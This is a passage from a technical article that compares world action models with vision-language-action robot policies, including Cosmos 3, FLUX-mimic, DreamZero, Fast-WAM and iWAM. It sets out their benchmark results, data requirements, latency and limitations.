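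NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on about 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples, which cover driving and first-person human motion as well as robots. One part of the network produces text and guides a diffusion transformer that generates images, video, sound and actions. The Nano policy is the 16-billion-parameter version, trained further on the DROID recordings of a Franka arm. It outputs commands and can also output a video of what the robot's cameras should see.

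To test where the Nano policy's ability comes from, NVIDIA trained two policies with the same recipe, robot data and computing power. The policy that started from the base checkpoint succeeded in 28.1% of RoboLab attempts, while the one that started from a checkpoint also trained on the varied action samples succeeded in 36.8%. NVIDIA credits the architecture for the improvement, but the action samples are the more obvious cause, given its own description of the test. The lower score nearly matches π0.5's 28.0% on the leaderboard, so Cosmos 3 clearly beat the VLA on this benchmark only after training on those samples.

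Black Forest Labs (BFL) built FLUX 3 Action from FLUX 3, its model for images, video and audio. FLUX 3 learned from tens of millions of hours of general video and hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, according to BFL's *FLUX 3 x mimic*. When BFL added action prediction to the training, people's ratings of the generated videos fell by up to 10%, then recovered within 3,500 training steps. This suggests that a video company could use one model for both video generation and robotics.

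FLUX-mimic is a related model that BFL developed with the robot company mimic robotics. Like X-World, it uses a small network to turn the video model's internal features into commands. Audi has tested and deployed it. BFL lists factory jobs for FLUX-mimic that include sorting parts into trays, pushing electronic control units into tight fixtures and handling soft seals and cables. Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab says the robots did soft-material work that conventional robots couldn't have done. The article's text gives no success rates or cycle times for Audi, so the work there is hard to compare with Praxis-1's plank trial.

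| Model | Pretraining | How it produces actions | Parameters | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 (WAM) | Mainly video | Predicts video and actions together | 27 billion | Weights and fine-tuning code, Apache 2.0 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Images, text and robot demonstrations | Generates actions without video | About 4 billion | Weights and code, with some parts unreleased |
| Cosmos3 Nano policy (WAM) | Images, video and action samples | Generates actions, with matching video if wanted | 16 billion | Weights, datasets and training recipe, commercial use allowed |
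| FLUX 3 Action (WAM) | Images, video and audio | Predicts video and actions together | 7 billion | Unclear |
| FLUX-mimic (WAM) | Same as FLUX 3 | Reads actions from unfinished video | Not given | BFL's article mentions no release |

### NVIDIA's argument for video

NVIDIA's article on WAMs repeats a slogan inspired by a talk from its researcher Jim Fan: "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models." The fullest evidence for this claim comes from DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter WAM that Ye and colleagues, including Fan, built from the open video generator Wan2.1.

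DreamZero's team trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot. The operators worked in 22 places, including homes, supermarkets and coffee shops, and aimed for variety instead of repeating the same task. An average recording lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small tasks. The team also trained two versions each of two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings. One version started from an image-text model with no robot experience, and the other from the released checkpoint, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of robot data.

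DreamZero made 62.2% of the possible progress on ten kinds of task from the recordings, tested with new objects in new places. The best VLA made 27.4%, and the VLAs without earlier robot training made almost none. On ten tasks that were not in the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% and the best VLA scored 16.3%. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so the rates of complete success would be lower.

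A second test used a Franka arm and the public DROID recordings. On 20 unfamiliar tasks with two attempts each, DreamZero succeeded 9 times out of 40, GR00T 5 times and π0.5 3 times. DreamZero's lead over π0.5 is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 30 if the attempts are independent. DreamZero is probably better, but this test alone isn't enough to establish that.

Ye and colleagues argue that a WAM benefits from varied data because it mainly has to learn which commands produce which movements, so it needs to see many different commands and movements. To test this, they trained one DreamZero model on 500 hours of varied data and another on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks. The first made 50% progress on easy tasks and the second 33%. VLAs of about 5 and 14 billion parameters trained on the varied data scored zero, often hovering near an object without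 touching it, so DreamZero's size can't explain its advantage. However, the comparison includes no VLA trained on the repeated demonstrations, so it is hard to tell whether the variety made these VLAs fail or whether they would have failed anyway.

DreamZero also adapted to another two-armed robot, YAM, from 55 demonstrations totaling about 30 minutes, as much data as Noble Machines used for its planks. The robot could then follow instructions about things it had never handled, such as teddy bears and paper bags. The two robots have similar grippers, which made this easier. The paper's discussion of the test gives no success rate and no result for a VLA trained on the same half hour. Ye and colleagues retrained DreamZero's whole video network because LoRA, which takes less computation, gave worse results. It is probably worth comparing LoRA with full training before using it to adapt Praxis-1.

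Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, without any robot commands, raised DreamZero's progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard error of that 16-point gain is about 12.9 points, so chance could explain it. A similar gain from 20 minutes of YAM video makes a real effect more likely, but the two gains aren't independent because they share a baseline.

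### Slow plans, wrong videos and missing forces

The most practical objection to WAMs is that they are slow. Without special optimisation, DreamZero took about 5.7 seconds on one processor to plan 1.6 seconds of motion, which is also the length of Praxis-1's plans. A robot that waited for each plan would stand still more than three quarters of the time.

Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds. They split the work between two processors, stored the weights less precisely and reused earlier results when the direction of the denoising had barely changed. Finally, they took one denoising step instead of four. At first this reduced progress on clearing a table from 83% to 52%, because the network had to produce clean commands while the video was still mostly noise, a combination that was rare in its training. Training it on noisier video raised progress to 74%.

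The result still needs two GB200 data-centre processors. Smaller WAMs are more practical. Cosmos 3's 4-billion-parameter version runs on a Jetson Thor and sends a robot 15 commands a second, and mimic robotics reports a reaction time of 101 milliseconds for FLUX-mimic, whose backbone runs on one RTX 5090. *ResWAM* (2026) lists times of 1.1 and 2.9 seconds for two older WAMs and 92 milliseconds for its own. So WAMs can be fast unless they are large and generate detailed video. Praxis-1 has nearly twice as many parameters as DreamZero and presumably depends on similar shortcuts.

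A wrong prediction can also mislead the arm. Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot followed faithfully. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues tested the effect of prediction errors in *mimic-video*, the WAM on which FLUX-mimic's design is based. When they gave the action network features from the real future video instead of a predicted one, it succeeded almost every time, so turning a correct video into commands is evidently easier than predicting one.

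One response is to use a better video model. DreamZero made 50% progress with a 14-billion-parameter video model and 21% with a 5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model more often predicted things that couldn't happen. Frequent replanning also helps.

Another reply is that the details of the predicted video may not matter much. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, a 2026 study from Samsung, Tang, Wang and colleagues altered the predicted frames while a policy was running. Mixing in up to 50% noise changed the commands by less than 1%. Swapping the order of the frames reduced success by 6 to 11 points on familiar tasks and by 24 to 32 points under changed conditions. The policies seem to rely on the rough order of events, so a slightly misshapen ball in the video may be harmless, but showing the release before the grasp is not.

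Force is harder to deal with, because video doesn't record how hard the fingers squeeze. But captioned photographs contain even less information about force, so this is a reason to give robots better sensors, whichever kind of model controls them. Ye and colleagues also say DreamZero has trouble with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

Prediction can make up for some of what a camera misses. Pai and colleagues tested their WAM on two arms whose human-like hands often hid the object they were holding. With one fixed camera, the WAM packed parcels successfully 72.2% of the time. A small policy without video pretraining succeeded 42.6% of the time, even with extra cameras on the wrists.

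### Does a VLA follow instructions better?

There is some evidence that VLAs are better with language. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Action Models*, trained π0.5 and DreamZero on the same 100 demonstrations for each of eight tasks. They then ran each model 48 times per task and gave partial credit. The robot had simple grippers in the first four tasks and human-like hands in the rest:

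| Task | π0.5 | DreamZero |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange fruit | 70.8% | 53.3% |
| Pack a backpack | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Replace a light bulb | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Fold towels | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| Move fruit with tongs | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Deal cards | 13.1% | 37.1% |
| Flip a scoreboard | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| Solve a cube puzzle | 36.1% | 42.5% |
| Average | 43.6% | 46.0% |

π0.5 led by more than 17 points on arranging fruit, where the robot has to pick the kind named in the instruction. DreamZero was slightly ahead on the scoreboard task, which Liu and colleagues also use as a test of reasoning because the robot has to count, so the evidence on language is mixed. DreamZero did better on all four tasks with human-like hands, perhaps because ordinary video is full of human hands.

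The same study found weaker results for WAMs in simulation. On 50 two-armed tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded 54.9% of the time and the WAM DreamZero 33.6%. When the team changed the lighting and textures and added clutter, the rates fell to 27.7% and 17.6%. Each model lost about half its successes, so DreamZero coped no better with the new surroundings than π0.5 did.

WAM developers have responded by adding language models. Liu and colleagues' own system writes a short program for the task while it predicts video and actions, and it scored 91.7% on arranging fruit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, use a vision-language model to break a long job into short instructions about twice a second. They also train their video compressor to preserve the meaning of a scene as well as its appearance. Such models combine elements of VLAs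 and WAMs, so the choice between the two is less stark than NVIDIA's slogan suggests.

### The same robot data, with and without video

Liu and colleagues gave both models the same demonstrations, but the models differed in size and had previously been trained on different robots. Pai and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They attached identical action networks to a 2-billion-parameter video model and a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and used the same robot datasets for both. Neither model had previously been trained at large scale on other robots' actions.

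The video version outperformed the VLA in every overall comparison. It succeeded 93.9% of the time on three groups of LIBERO's simulated tasks, against 85.9% for the VLA, and 46.9% against 35.4% on SimplerEnv tasks with a WidowX arm. In the parcel-packing test on real robots, it succeeded 72.2% of the time, against 22.2% for the VLA. The video version also needed only a tenth of the LIBERO demonstrations to match the VLA's best result, and it still succeeded 77% of the time with a single demonstration per task.

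This is strong evidence that video is the better starting point when robot data is scarce. However, each training update took about 69 times as many calculations as the VLA's. Pai and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile because computing power is easier to get than expert demonstrations.

BFL cites the tenfold saving to argue for FLUX-mimic and adds that its newer training method halves the number of training steps. Fewer steps reduce computing time, but they don't necessarily mean that a factory can record fewer demonstrations.

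A VLA trained on plenty of robot data competes better with WAMs. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists figures for the released π0.5 that average 98.3% on the same three LIBERO groups, though π0.5 usually has more camera views than Pai and colleagues allowed. Yuan and colleagues also used 60 hours of demonstrations to train several policies to fold towels. The released π0.5 was the fastest and most reliable, but without its earlier robot training it did much worse than the WAMs. Robot data can evidently make up for a lack of video, at least on tasks like these, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't always do so in new places.

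Comparisons of finished models are less useful for deciding between the approaches. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that WAMs were generally more robust to noise, lighting and moved objects, but not to changes in viewpoint or geometry. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), however, gives Physical Intelligence's OpenPI 85.3% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the original LIBERO scenes, and a WAM called Fast-WAM 70.7%. It warns that this difference can't be attributed to architecture because the models also differ in data and scale. Scores also depend on the test conditions. *GreenWAM* (2026) lists Fast-WAM at 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus, and the two Fast-WAM scores differ partly because IndustrialVLA-Bench left reworded instructions out of its average.

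### Does the robot need to predict the video?

Yuan and colleagues built Fast-WAM to test whether predicting future video helps while the robot is running or only during training. Fast-WAM doesn't generate video while the robot is running, and it produces commands in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 milliseconds for a version that generates the video first.

Skipping the video made little difference to success rates. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded 91.8% of the time, the video-first version 91.3% and a joint version 90.6%. Removing video prediction from training as well lowered success to 83.8% on RoboTwin and 10% on the real towel task. All of these models started from the same pretrained video generator, so the drop shows the value of continuing to predict video while learning to control a robot.

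However, the training data included scenes like those in the test. Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, repeated the comparison in places the robot had never seen and got a very different answer. The table sets their results beside those from RoboTwin and from Stanford's *OpenWAM*, which tested LIBERO-Long:

| Test | Conditions | Actions without predicted video | Video first, then actions |
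|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | Familiar | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| LIBERO-Long | Familiar | 97.0% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Altered | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| DROID policy, simulated tasks | New | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID policy, real tasks | New | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The gaps in the last two rows are far too large to be due to chance. But they may overstate the difference in skill, because an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. When the task was to put three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM policy placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never all three. Kapoor and colleagues also trained this version of Fast-WAM themselves and had a competing method to promote.

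Tang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Letting the action network see the predicted video raised success by about 15 points on LIBERO-Plus but lowered it by 2 to 4 points on familiar tasks. Training on video prediction also raised success on LIBERO-Plus, from 78.0% to 81.2%, but a policy trained on actions alone did best on the familiar tasks. Yuan and colleagues found instead that video training helps even on familiar tasks, though the two studies used different networks and benchmarks.

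Kapoor and colleagues' own method, iWAM, is meant to get the benefit of a predicted future from a single pass through the video network. An ordinary video model can't do this well because its single-pass prediction averages the possible futures, such as the two paths round the mug. Random noise also causes trouble in training, because it may correspond to a future in which the gripper goes right while the recorded commands move it left.

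To match the two, iWAM works out which noise would have produced the recorded future. In simplified form:

$$\epsilon^* = y + \bar{v}_{0 \to 1}(y)$$

where $y$ is the compressed future video from the recording, $\bar{v}_{0 \to 1}$ is the average direction from clean video to noise, and $\epsilon^*$ is the matching noise. The video network then makes one pass from $\epsilon^*$ back towards the video, and the action network learns from the features inside it. On the robot, where there is no recorded future, the method starts from random noise and makes the same single pass.

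iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated attempts in new scenes and 85.0% of the real ones, with about a sixth of the delay of generating the video first. The released π0.5 reached 65.0% on the same simulated tasks, well above Fast-WAM and well below the policies that used a predicted future. A developer who wants to speed up Praxis-1 by skipping its video should therefore test the faster version in an unfamiliar room, because a test at the usual workbench could easily miss the damage.
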